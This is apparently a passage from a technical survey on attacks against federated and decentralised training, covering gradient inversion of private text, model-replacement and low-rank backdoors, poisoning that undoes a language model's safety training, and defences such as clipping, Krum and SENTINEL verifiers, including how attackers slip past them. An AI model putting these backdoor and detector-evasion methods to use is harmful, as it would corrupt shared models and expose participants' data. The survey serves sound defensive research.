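Each row of $Z$ is a list of numbers representing one token of the private text, and every column of the gradient is a mixture of those rows. If the text has 100 tokens and each row contains 1,000 numbers, the mixtures cover at most 100 of 1,000 directions. The row for a wrong token will almost certainly point partly outside those directions, so the attacker can reject that guess. With 1,000 or more tokens, the mixtures can cover every direction, and the test can no longer reject wrong guesses.

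*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to attack Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google. The attacker is a server that follows the protocol but studies the gradient one participant sends. With eight passages of 16 tokens each, the recovered text scored 92 out of 100 for overlap with the original tokens. Rounding the gradients to 16-bit numbers, which reduced an earlier attack's score to zero, lowered this attack's score only from 99 to 95 with four passages. The attack weakens as the number of tokens approaches the length of the model's internal lists.

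An ordinary participant has a harder task, because it sees only the combined update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can be enough to recover other participants' training text. Each participant receives the weights before and after a round, so it can work out the average gradient and subtract its own share. The attacker then proposes sentences, checks whether each one's gradient is present in what remains, and subtracts those it confirms, which makes the other sentences easier to find. In one test with 128 short film-review sentences from four participants, the first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly and seven more passes brought the total to 100.

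The attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences from averages containing up to four times as many tokens as the usual limit. *SOMP* (2026), an attack designed for servers that face larger batches, recovered no complete sentence in the same comparison. But the texts were short. On emails, recovery was complete with a cap of 48 tokens but fell sharply at 96, where only two thirds of the sentences the attack "confirmed" were real. Recovery also falls towards zero for very large averages, and random noise in the gradients stopped exact recovery at every noise level tested. The full attack works only on models that run two parts of each layer side by side. There is a less precise version for the more common design, which runs them one after the other.

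Du and colleagues concluded in 2024 that gradient inversion was "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They argued that earlier studies had made the attack too easy by assuming one batch and one training step, and that it worked only early in training. Since then, TIGER has shown that rounding isn't a dependable defence for text, and Shrikanth and colleagues saw no change across 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps. Du and colleagues' other objections have held up better, since long texts and noise still hinder the attacks. Kalikman and colleagues leave compressed updates, such as those Covenant-72B's participants exchanged, for future work.

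A dishonest server can make training examples easier to recover from the gradients by altering the model before sending it out. *Hear No Evil* (2025) proposes that participants check for this by running statistical tests on the weights before training, and argues that with such checks these attacks aren't a serious threat in practice. The tests can't detect a server that only reads what it receives, because it leaves the model unchanged.

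### Reading a neighbour's activations

A participant in a pipeline receives activations computed from the private text, though it never sees the whole gradient. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) describes an attack on a run that fine-tunes a publicly available model. The attacker runs public text through the original model and trains a second model to turn the resulting activations back into words. It then applies that model to the activations it receives during the real run. The method works because fine-tuning changes the activations of the early layers very little.

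In one study, the attacker held the third of six stages and did not disturb the training. When the victim was GPT2-XL, the attacker recovered 62% of the email addresses in a set of personal records exactly. The attack needs a public starting model, so it would be much harder against a model that strangers were training from scratch, as in the large internet pre-training runs so far. Those runs also use web text, which contains little worth stealing.

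An agent's records would be far more valuable to an attacker. A log of its work can include private messages, database results, internal file names and the credentials it used to call tools. A thief can use a password or access token to enter another system immediately, and the agent's permissions determine how much damage the thief can do there. Dai and colleagues come closest to testing this, since their records contained phone numbers, identity numbers and Bitcoin addresses as well as emails.

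Agents' logs would also be difficult to recover from gradients. They often run to thousands of tokens, and credentials such as access tokens are random strings, which a language model can't help an attacker guess. When Shrikanth and colleagues stopped using the model to favor fluent English, their attack recovered 48 sentences instead of 100. Developers can remove credentials before training and replace any that leak. They can't do the same for a patient's medical history, which is also written in the ordinary language these attacks recover best.

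### Stealing the weights

Participants may also want to steal the model. With data parallelism or outsourced rollouts, each participant receives a complete copy and can simply keep it. A company that wants to keep its weights secret can't safely use strangers' machines this way unless the hardware prevents the machines' owners from reading the weights.

Pipeline parallelism is less safe than it seems, because an attacker can leave, rejoin under a new identity and receive a different stage. Suppose an attacker has 0.1% of the machines in a run with seven stages and ten copies of each. If the operator reassigns machines at random, the attacker has about a 1% chance of getting any particular stage each time. After 500 reassignments, the attacker has about a 95% chance of having held all seven.

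*Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes changing the stages over time so that stages copied at different times don't work together. To illustrate with single numbers, the first stage might double its output while the second halves its input, which leaves the final answer the same. Later, the first stage multiplies its output by a further five and the second divides its input by the same amount. An attacker who combines the old first stage with the new second stage gets one fifth of the correct answer. The real method uses large random matrices instead of single numbers, and participants discard each matrix after applying it.

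In tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, repairing a model assembled from mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets a higher standard: theft should cost more than training the model again. Saving up to 40% of the computing could still make theft attractive when a model is expensive to train. The tests ran on a single machine, and the method assumes that most participants are honest. If the method works, nobody outside the run can inspect the weights for dangerous behavior, and no single participant can switch the model off.

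### Masks and noise

Secure aggregation lets a server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Suppose phone A's update to a weight is +0.10 and phone B's is −0.20. The phones share a random number, say 5.37, that the server doesn't have. Phone A adds it to its update and sends 5.47, while phone B subtracts it and sends −5.57. Each message looks meaningless by itself, but the server adds them and gets −0.10, the correct total.

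With more devices, every pair shares its own random number, or mask, and all the masks cancel in the sum. Practical versions use whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a masked value doesn't reveal the size of the original. They also need a way to remove the masks left uncancelled when a device loses its connection partway through a round.

The sum can still reveal information. In the example, phone A can subtract its own +0.10 from the total and learn exactly what phone B sent. An attacker who controls every participant but one can do the same in a larger group, which is another use for a Sybil attack. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues starts from the average, so masks wouldn't stop it. Masks also prevent the server from inspecting individual updates for tampering, which is a problem for the defences in the next section.

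Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from the result, including the sum. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of outcomes $S$,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one person's data can change the odds of any outcome, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, one person's participation can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. Developers usually achieve this by capping the size of each contribution and adding random noise. The cap alone isn't enough, and it made no difference to the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues.

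Noise also makes the model less accurate. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B with different amounts of noise and tested it on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy hardly changed until the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01, and it approached random guessing at 1. They tried their attack only up to 0.001, where it still scored 71 for a single passage but just 19 for eight. A defender could therefore add ten times that much noise and lose little accuracy on this test, although nobody has shown how well the attack would work at that level. They also didn't calculate $\varepsilon$, so we can't tell from their results how strong a formal privacy guarantee is possible before the model loses too much accuracy.

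Adding noise to hide each participant's contribution to an average reduces accuracy more when there are fewer participants. Ten hospitals need about 100 times as much noise in the average as 1,000 hospitals would for the same level of protection. Small groups of organisations, which are the most likely to start training agents together, would therefore lose the most accuracy.

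## False updates in shared training

Data parallelism and federated learning both average the participants' updates, so each participant has some influence over the finished model. A compromised participant can exploit this by sending an update that honest training would not have produced.

Some attackers want to make the model worse in general (untargeted poisoning). A company might do this to a rival's product. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. A backdoored phone keyboard might recommend one brand whenever somebody types a particular phrase, and otherwise work normally. Ordinary tests will miss a backdoor unless one of them contains the trigger. Untargeted poisoning lowers test scores, but the drop can go unnoticed. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) points out that an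 operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy has no way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

An attacker who controls a device can write its update directly and choose any numbers, while one who only poisons the device's data, as with the forged hospital referrals, is limited to updates that some set of examples would produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a function that returns the larger of two inputs. Its gradient is always 0 or 1, so an attacker can send a gradient of 7 only by writing the update directly.

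A dishonest participant can also cheat by overstating how many examples it has, because federated averaging weights each update by the number claimed. In the earlier example, three phones with 500, 300 and 200 examples moved a weight from 1.00 to 1.07. If the third phone had claimed 20,000 examples instead of 200, its update would have made up 96% of the average and the weight would have moved to 1.38, even though the update itself would have looked normal.

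### Replacing the model in one round

Poisoned data alone works poorly when updates from many honest participants dilute its effect. If 100 participants count equally and one proposes changing a model weight by 0.5, that proposal moves the average by only 0.005. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can overcome this by scaling up its update before sending it. In this example, the attacker would propose a change of 50 to move the weight by 0.5.

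The attacker can do the same for every weight at once. Suppose the current model is $G$ and the attacker has trained a backdoored version $X$. With $n$ equal participants, it sends

$$\Delta_{\text{attacker}} = n\,(X - G)$$

The server divides the attacker's update by $n$ and adds it to $G$, which gives $X$ plus the honest participants' contributions. Late in training, the honest updates are small and mostly cancel out, so the new shared model is nearly identical to the attacker's. This attack is called model replacement.

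Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 100 participants, where the backdoor made the model label certain cars, such as green ones, as birds. They also tested it on a word predictor trained on posts from about 83,000 Reddit users, treating each user as a participant. That backdoor made the model complete a sentence chosen by the attacker with a word the attacker also chose. In both cases, one attacker selected for a single training round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Poisoning the data alone did not plant a backdoor in one round.

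The success rate then declined as honest participants continued training. An attacker needed to control only 0.01% of the participants, or about eight people, to keep the rate at an average of 50% in the word predictor. With poisoned data alone, an attacker would need 400 participants according to the paper's introduction, but 2.5%, or about 2,000, according to its results.

Backdoors tied to unusual sentences lasted longer than others because honest training rarely overwrote them. The word predictor's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, made up 94% of its weights, and participants changed only the embeddings of words that appeared in their own text. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Neurotoxin, a later attack that applies the same idea to any model by changing only the weights that honest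 participants seldom change.

Model replacement is easy to spot if the server looks at the updates, because an update 100 times the usual size stands out. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls the attack less realistic than slow poisoning over many rounds. It adds that a backdoor from a single participant may fade as training goes on.

### Limiting the size of an update

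The simplest defence is norm clipping. The norm of an update is its overall length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. The server chooses a limit $M$ and shrinks any longer update until it fits:

$$\Delta_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{\Delta}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert / M)}$$

With one weight and a limit of 1, the attacker's update of 50 is clipped to 1. Averaged over 100 participants, that moves the weight by 0.01. The attacker would need at least 50 rounds to reach 0.5, assuming the server selects it every time and honest participants don't push the weight back. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tested clipping against an attacker who knows the limit and stays just within it. It also tested adding a little random noise, much less than privacy would require, because the noise only had to disrupt the backdoor.

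Clipping seems to work better for images than for text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% in an image classifier without making the model less useful. On three tasks using Reddit comments, the backdoor still worked 60 to 70% of the time with clipping.

One likely reason is that limiting an update's total length doesn't limit how an attacker distributes it across the weights. An honest update of length 1, spread evenly over 10,000 weights, changes each by 0.01. An attacker that concentrates the same length in 100 weights can change each by 0.1, and if those weights represent rare words, few honest participants will change them back. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested an attack confined to rare words.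 At the tightest limit that didn't harm the model's ordinary performance, the backdoor was nearly as strong as without clipping. Tighter limits weakened the backdoor but also made the model worse.

### Rules that ignore outliers

Clipping makes a suspicious update smaller but still counts it, whereas robust aggregation rules try to leave it out. These rules are needed because, as *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved, no rule that adds up updates in fixed proportions can tolerate even one participant that sends arbitrary values. An attacker who knows what the others will send can choose an update that produces any total the attacker wants.

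Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 50 to a weight. The mean is 10.8, far from what any honest participant proposed. The median, the middle value when the numbers are in order, is 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest, which gives 1.03. The median and trimmed mean treat every weight separately, so a participant's update can count for some weights and not for others.

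Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one participant's entire update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then chooses the update with the lowest score. With five participants, of whom at most one is dishonest, Krum counts the two nearest neighbours. If the updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50, each 1.0 scores 0.01, because its nearest neighbours are the other 1.0 and a value 0.1 away. The updates 0.9 and 1.1 each score 0.02, and 50 scores about 4,800, so Krum chooses 1.0. A variant called Multi-Krum selects several updates this way and averages them.

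Krum applies only one participant's update each round, so if it picks the attacker's, honest updates don't dilute it. The attacker therefore doesn't have to scale up its update nearly as much. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) reports a test with ten participants in which Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. The attacker had trained its model to do well on the main task too, which kept its update close to the honest ones.

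### Biases too small to filter

An attacker can also avoid the outlier rules by sending a plausible value. If the fifth participant sends 0.9 instead of 50, it matches an honest participant's value, so a filter cannot distinguish the two. But the mean falls from 1.0 to 0.98. The trimmed mean falls further, to 0.97, because it now drops the 1.1 and one of the two 0.9s. The median stays at 1.0. Krum could choose either 0.9 or 1.0, since both score 0.01.

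A bias of 2% in one weight does little harm, but an attacker can bias millions of weights in every round. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg developed this attack in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) for data-parallel training, where all the workers train on similar data. Without seeing the honest updates, the attacker can estimate their average and spread from the machines it controls. It then shifts each weight's update from that average by an amount common among honest workers. An attacker with 24 of 50 workers can control the median, because it needs only two honest workers whose values lie beyond its own.

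Krum fails against this attack because small random differences across many weights add up to a large distance between honest updates. Suppose honest updates vary randomly around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 10,000 weights. Two honest updates will then be about 14.1 apart, but an update that is exactly 0.05 below the average in every weight will be only about 11.2 from an honest one. Krum would therefore select the attacker's update, even though it is the only one that is wrong in the same direction in every weight.

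Baruch and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy by 50% by sending false updates from 20% of the workers training it. They also planted backdoors without reducing accuracy. The attack got past two defenses, the trimmed mean and Krum, as well as Bulyan, which combines them.

The median can also fail when honest participants disagree about which way a weight should move. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest workers propose changes of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1. Two attackers propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the weight moves in the wrong direction even though most participants are honest.

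### Honest participants that look like attackers

Outlier rules assume that honest updates resemble one another. This is reasonable in a data centre where every machine receives a random share of the same text, but federated learning exists largely because participants have different data. Suppose four general hospitals propose changes close to zero for some weight, and a children's hospital proposes 2.0 because it often treats an illness the others rarely see. The median is close to zero, so the model learns nothing from the children's hospital. Krum and the trimmed mean would also discard its proposal. None of these rules can distinguish it from an attack, because the server doesn't receive the patient records that would explain the difference.

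Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that a federated server has to accept unusual updates, even from participants whose local models are inaccurate, or there would be little point in including them. This makes malicious updates harder to detect. They trained the attacker's model with a penalty for looking abnormal to the server's detector, and the resulting models passed the check with their backdoor intact.

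Shejwalkar and colleagues measured how much the rules reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking. They trained an image classifier with 1,000 simulated participants whose data differed. The table gives each rule's accuracy and its results in the five-participant example.

| Rule | Result when the fifth update is 50 | Result when it is 0.9 | Accuracy with uneven data and no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
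| Mean | 10.8 | 0.98 | 86.6% |
| Mean after clipping at 2 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 0.97 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0.9 or 1.0 | 46.9% |

Krum cut the model's accuracy almost in half because it used only one participant's data per round. Multi-Krum avoided most of this loss and reached 86.2% accuracy.

### What secure aggregation hides

All these defences require the server to read each participant's update. Secure aggregation prevents this by masking the updates so that the server can compute only their sum. In the example, the server would divide the total, 54, by five to get 10.8. That average might look suspicious, but the server couldn't compute the median or identify which participant had sent the 50. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore say that secure aggregation makes their attack easier.

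An operator could ask participants to clip their updates before masking them, but a compromised participant would skip that step. In principle, each participant could attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is within the limit. The median and Krum would need a more complex protocol, because they compare participants' values. The server can also test the combined model after each round and discard the round if accuracy has dropped, but this test won't reveal a backdoor.

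Operators therefore have to decide which threat worries them more. A server that inspects updates can filter out some attacks, but it can also try to reconstruct the training data from them, as Kalikman and colleagues did. Hospitals that don't trust the server with patients' records may have to accept weaker protection against false updates from one another.

### How many participants an attacker can control

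Many of the experiments above assumed that the attacker controlled a large share of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this made federated learning look much more vulnerable than it is. Earlier work on untargeted poisoning had assumed that 20 to 50% of participants were compromised. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so compromising even 25% of them would mean taking over 250 million phones.

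By one estimate, attackers who falsify updates can realistically control at most 0.01% of devices, because they must break into each one, while attackers who only poison data can control up to 0.1%. The server selects a small fraction of the devices each round. If 0.01% of devices are compromised and the server picks 50, about one round in 200 will include an attacker. At 0.1%, about one round in 20 will.

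Under these assumptions, even plain averaging produced usable models, although the accuracy losses weren't always small. The paper's introduction gives a drop from 83.4% to 73.4% on a handwriting task when 0.01% of participants sent falsified updates, but the results section gives a loss of only about 2 points from 82.3%. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks within the realistic range reduced accuracy by at most 1 point on all three tasks. In a much longer run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants compromised, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean fully withstood the attacks, and clipping lost less than 5 points. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping, which takes far less computation than Multi-Krum, is enough for production systems. They also recommend limiting how much data each device may contribute.

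One paper argues that falsified updates are impractical in federations of up to about 100 organisations, because an attacker would have to break into a member such as a bank or hospital and keep access throughout training, or persuade a member to break its contract. In the paper's simulation of 50 organisations, poisoned data had no effect, even when the updates were combined by plain averaging.

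The argument is convincing for untargeted attacks on a keyboard with a billion users, but it assumes that the operator has already dealt with Sybil attacks, which may not hold in a permissionless run. It also assumes a very large number of participants. In a fleet of 5,000 robots, a single compromised robot is 0.02% of the fleet, twice the limit. In a group of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, one compromised hospital is always 10% of the participants.

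Cost is also less of an obstacle than the percentages suggest. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues reasonably add that criminals with so many phones could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware, but a government that wanted to influence a model might not care about profit.

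The findings don't cover backdoors, which is their most important limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that simple data poisoning can insert a backdoor despite the best defences of the time, while similar poisoning has no effect on general accuracy. This makes sense because an untargeted attack has to overcome what the honest participants are teaching the model, whereas a backdoor concerns inputs that their data may not cover.

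Later researchers have tried to answer the argument with more practical attacks. *BadSampler* (2024) presents an untargeted attack and says that its experiments stay within the ranges Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) present an attack that doesn't require compromised devices to coordinate. Earlier attacks needed these devices to exchange information so that they could send matching updates, which would require a network that security software might detect. In XFED, malware on each device works out a false update from that device's own data and the models it has received. Mouri and colleagues report that this got past eight defences on six datasets. A server with a small trusted dataset of its own could limit the damage, but they object that this violates the principle that the server holds no participants' data.

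XFED makes it easier to run a large attack but doesn't show that a small one works. Mouri and colleagues still describe about 20% of participants as typical for success, and rely on the possibility of malware spreading that far. They also agree that coordinated attacks on groups of organisations are unrealistic. Other recent work hasn't shown that a small attack works either. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) tests networks of 40 to 300 participants with 5 to 45% of them malicious, which is much closer in size to a small federation than to a billion phones.

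### Poisoning a shared language model

The experiments most relevant to agents involve fine-tuning language models. Participants usually use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which means they train and send only small matrices of added weights. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described backdoors in this setting as underexplored.

A relatively small share of participants can undo a model's safety training. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with honest participants using ordinary chat data and malicious ones using harmful data. They then used another model to score the safety of its answers to harmful requests. When 20% of participants were malicious, the safety score fell from 75.8 to 20.8. Its general helpfulness score rose slightly, from 2.72 to 3.18, so an operator who checked only helpfulness would have seen nothing wrong.

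The standard rules didn't help much. With 30% malicious participants, the safety score was 14.8 under plain averaging, 20.6 with Multi-Krum and 11.4 with the trimmed mean. Tao and colleagues' defence uses a probe, a small classifier trained beforehand on examples of benign and malicious updates, and gives suspicious participants less weight. Its three versions brought the score back to between 66.0 and 77.1.

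These are strong results, but the malicious participants computed their updates by training normally on harmful data. An attacker who writes its update directly could try to make it look benign to the probe, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker did with earlier detectors. The highest-scoring version relies on an extra set of added weights that each participant trains only for inspection, but a participant that controls its own machine could presumably train those on harmless data.

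Backdoors can also enter through honest participants. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, had ten participants fine-tune two 7-billion-parameter models on question-answering data that an outsider had contaminated. This could happen if several organisations used the same public dataset. In one version the trigger was the word "Firstly". When 10% of the examples were poisoned and spread across all the participants, the backdoor worked 93 to 99.5% of the time. At 2% it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

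The effect depended heavily on how many participants had the poisoned data. When one participant in ten had it, and it made up 10% of that participant's examples, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. When four in ten had it, the backdoor worked over 60% of the time. A single hospital with some forged records would therefore have had little effect in this test, while a contaminated dataset used by most of the group would have been very effective.

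In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum and FreqFed, which looks for unusual patterns in the updates, kept the backdoor's success close to zero as long as fewer than half the participants had poisoned data. This result is more favourable than the paper's abstract, which describes the existing defences as "fundamentally ineffective". Both defences failed once most participants had poisoned data, because the poisoned updates were then the normal ones. The participants in the main tests also had similar data, which suits Krum much better than the uneven data that hurt it in Shejwalkar and colleagues' comparison.

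One participant in ten can do more damage if all its data is designed for the attack. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an attacker who wants the shared model to reveal other participants' secrets. In a test with small models from the GPT-2 family, the attacker trained only on examples meant to make the model memorise and leak a certain type of information. The attacker never saw the 100 secrets held by other participants, but the finished model leaked them, and its ordinary performance didn't suffer. The server used plain averaging, so the test didn't measure how well clipping or a robust rule would have worked.

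LoRA also introduces its own weakness. Each participant sends two matrices, $A$ and $B$, but the change to the model is their product. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that servers check the matrices separately but not their product. To illustrate with single numbers instead of matrices, suppose honest values of $A$ and $B$ lie between −2 and 2 and their product is usually about 0.5. An attacker can send −2 and 2, each within the normal range, and produce a change of −4. The paper reports that the attack evaded standard detectors on three families of language models. A server that can see both matrices could multiply them before checking, but secure aggregation would hide both from it.

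*ProtegoFed* (2026) has participants look for poisoned examples in their own data and remove them before training. When false data has reached many participants, this is a better first defence than filtering updates on the server. The participants share information because one of them alone may have too few examples to recognise an attack. This method could protect hospitals that had all downloaded the same contaminated dataset. It would not stop an attacker who controls a hospital's training machine, because the attacker could leave the poisoned examples in.

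## Tampering by a participant that holds part of the model

Robust aggregation needs several proposed updates to the same weights. In a pipeline, each machine passes its activations to the next without averaging them with any others, so a false result reaches the next machine unchanged.

Taking the median of several machines' activations wouldn't protect against tampering, even in a large run where several machines hold the same layers. If one is processing a recipe and another a rental contract, their activations will be very different even if both compute them correctly, and the median would represent neither text. Machines that hold the same layers average their weight updates, and the rules from the previous section can protect that average, but not the activations or the gradients that travel back along the pipeline.

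*Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) also describes two practical obstacles to defence. Most organisers can afford only one pipeline, so no second machine does the same job. A defence would have to check every exchange between stages, instead of one set of updates per round.

### How one machine's error spreads

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models split into six stages. In some training steps, a middle stage either reversed the signs of its activations or sent back random noise instead of gradients. When it reversed the signs in 70% of steps, the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on web text rose from 53 to 3,226, which makes the model useless.

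When the attacker interfered in 30% of training steps, the results were inconsistent. Perplexity rose to 989 on web text, but on scientific abstracts the attacked model scored 29, better than the 35 of the model trained without an attack. Lu and colleagues suspect that the unattacked models had overfitted, or learned their training examples too closely, and that the interference happened to reduce this. The experiment shows that sustained tampering can ruin a training run, but it does not establish how much occasional tampering a run can tolerate.

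An operator would soon notice damage on this scale, but finding the machine responsible is harder because later layers can amplify its error. If each stage increased the error by half, an error of 1% would grow to about 58% after ten stages. The attacker's output might then pass a check that an honest machine ten stages later failed, even though the honest machine computed correctly from the input it received. An operator who banned machines for failing the check would then remove the honest machine while the attacker stayed in the system.

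In Lu and colleagues' solution, each machine holds a copy of the previous stage's layers and repeats that stage's computation. Each machine also receives the output from two stages back, because an attacker could otherwise run the correct computation on a made-up input. If the results don't match, there are three suspects, which a trusted central server can narrow to two. The drawback is that the machines do everything twice.

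### Verifiers between the stages

In March 2026, researchers at Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, proposed a check that takes less computation. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) places a trusted computer, the verifier, between each pair of stages and routes all traffic through it. The verifier checks whether each machine's output resembles what that stage normally produces, without repeating any of the work.

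For this it keeps a running average. If $\bar h_t$ is the average of the activations that all machines at a stage send in step $t$, the verifier updates its reference $m$ by

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, a reference of 2.00 and a new average of 2.10 give an updated reference of 0.9 × 2.00 + 0.1 × 2.10 = 2.01. The reference smooths differences between batches of text but still follows the slow changes that training causes. The verifier keeps a second running average for the gradients that travel in the other direction.

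SENTINEL uses four measures to compare a machine's output with the reference: the average absolute difference, the difference in pattern after both sets of numbers are rescaled, the share of numbers whose signs differ, and the difference in the overall spread of values. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested each measure alone against a mixture of attacks. The best one caught 89% of attackers, but 29% of the machines it flagged were honest. With all four together, the verifiers caught 92% of attackers, and 16% of the flagged machines were honest.

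The verifier uses recent distances for machines that passed the check to set limits on what counts as unusual. It finds the median of these distances and their quartiles, the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter. If the quartiles are 0.40 and 0.60 and the median is 0.50, the usual statistical rule allows values up to 1.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.30 from the median, so the verifier flags any machine whose distance is below 0.20 or above 0.80. It widens or narrows this range to keep false alarms near a chosen rate, such as 1%.

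A machine is normally banned when its violation count reaches five. Each violation adds one to the count, and 100 clean steps in a row subtract one. Only extreme outputs, about 100 times over the limit, lead to an immediate ban. If more than half of a stage's machines look abnormal at the same moment, the verifier treats this as a change in the training itself and discards the alarms.

Because errors can spread, a verifier that flags a machine warns all the verifiers further along. They mark that batch as tainted, stop counting its abnormalities against the machines that process it, and leave it out of their running averages. When the gradients come back, the verifiers replace those for the tainted batch with the running average. Training continues without alerting the attacker.

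This works less well when the system sends each batch to whichever machine is free, as in SWARM, a system for decentralised pipeline training. In a fixed grid, an undetected attacker always feeds the same machine in the next stage, so in the worst case the verifiers wrongly accuse one line of machines. In SWARM, the attacker's output can reach any machine in the next stage and distort every verifier's reference. Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that the verifiers could then flag all the honest machines at a stage, and they leave the problem for later work.

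### What the verifiers caught and missed

The main experiment used a 600-million-parameter model with 16 stages and eight simulated machines per stage. A quarter of the machines in each attacked stage were malicious, and a quarter of the malicious machines were attacking at any one time. The table shows some of the results after 5,000 steps, with losses measured on text the model hadn't seen.

| What the attackers sent | Attackers caught | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
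|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | – | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| Zeros instead of activations | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from much earlier steps | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Activations with random noise added | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients from much earlier steps | 100% | 3.83 | 10.16 |
| Noise resembling normal gradients | 75–79% | 3.94–3.97 | 4.17–4.22 |
| Gradients with all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
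| Gradients with some signs reversed | 0% | 3.94–3.99 | 3.93–3.99 |

In nine of the twelve versions of the false-activation attack tested, SENTINEL caught every attacker and flagged no honest machines, usually within six or seven steps. Without it, machines that sent zeros brought the loss to 11.76, about what a model would score by guessing at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers that knew the method, kept their own running average and drifted slowly towards a false target, and the verifiers caught all of them.

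False gradients were harder to detect than false activations. SENTINEL missed every attacker that reversed gradient signs, probably because honest gradients vary around zero from one batch to the next. If the reference is 0.0 and the true gradient is 0.3, sending −0.3 leaves the distance from the reference at 0.3. Many activations have a stable sign, which makes a reversal easier to detect. If the reference is 2.0, reversing an activation of 2.1 increases the distance from 0.1 to 4.1.

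Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, which is true of several but not all of them. The worst of the sign reversals raised the loss by 0.17, which means about 19% higher perplexity. That increase is larger than the difference between their two models, where the one with twice as many parameters had a loss only about 0.10 lower, although other details of the two runs also differed.

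Their mathematical argument has a related gap. It assumes a fixed limit $\tau$ and a distance measure that can't react too sharply. If an attacker changes its output by at most $\varepsilon$, and a fraction $\gamma$ of the stage's machines are malicious, the attack can raise the measured distance by at most

$$L\,(1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon$$

where $L$ limits how strongly the measure reacts to a change. This proves that a small enough change will escape detection. The conclusion that undetected attackers can do only limited harm requires the converse, that every change that escapes is small. Reversing the signs of a gradient is a large change that the measures barely register.

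SENTINEL's results were also less consistent in other settings. The 4-billion-parameter test simulated 176 machines on eight graphics chips, and 37.5% of the machines in each attacked stage were malicious. SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and 95% of the machines it flagged were malicious. Almost a third of the attackers stayed in the run, but the final loss was still 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

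In a test with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL caught every attacker that sent old activations, but five of every eight machines it flagged were honest. Each attacked stage had three malicious machines and five honest ones, so a verifier that flagged every machine in those stages would have got the same result. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they had tuned the method less for this model, but an operator facing a new attack on a new model won't have been able to tune for it either.

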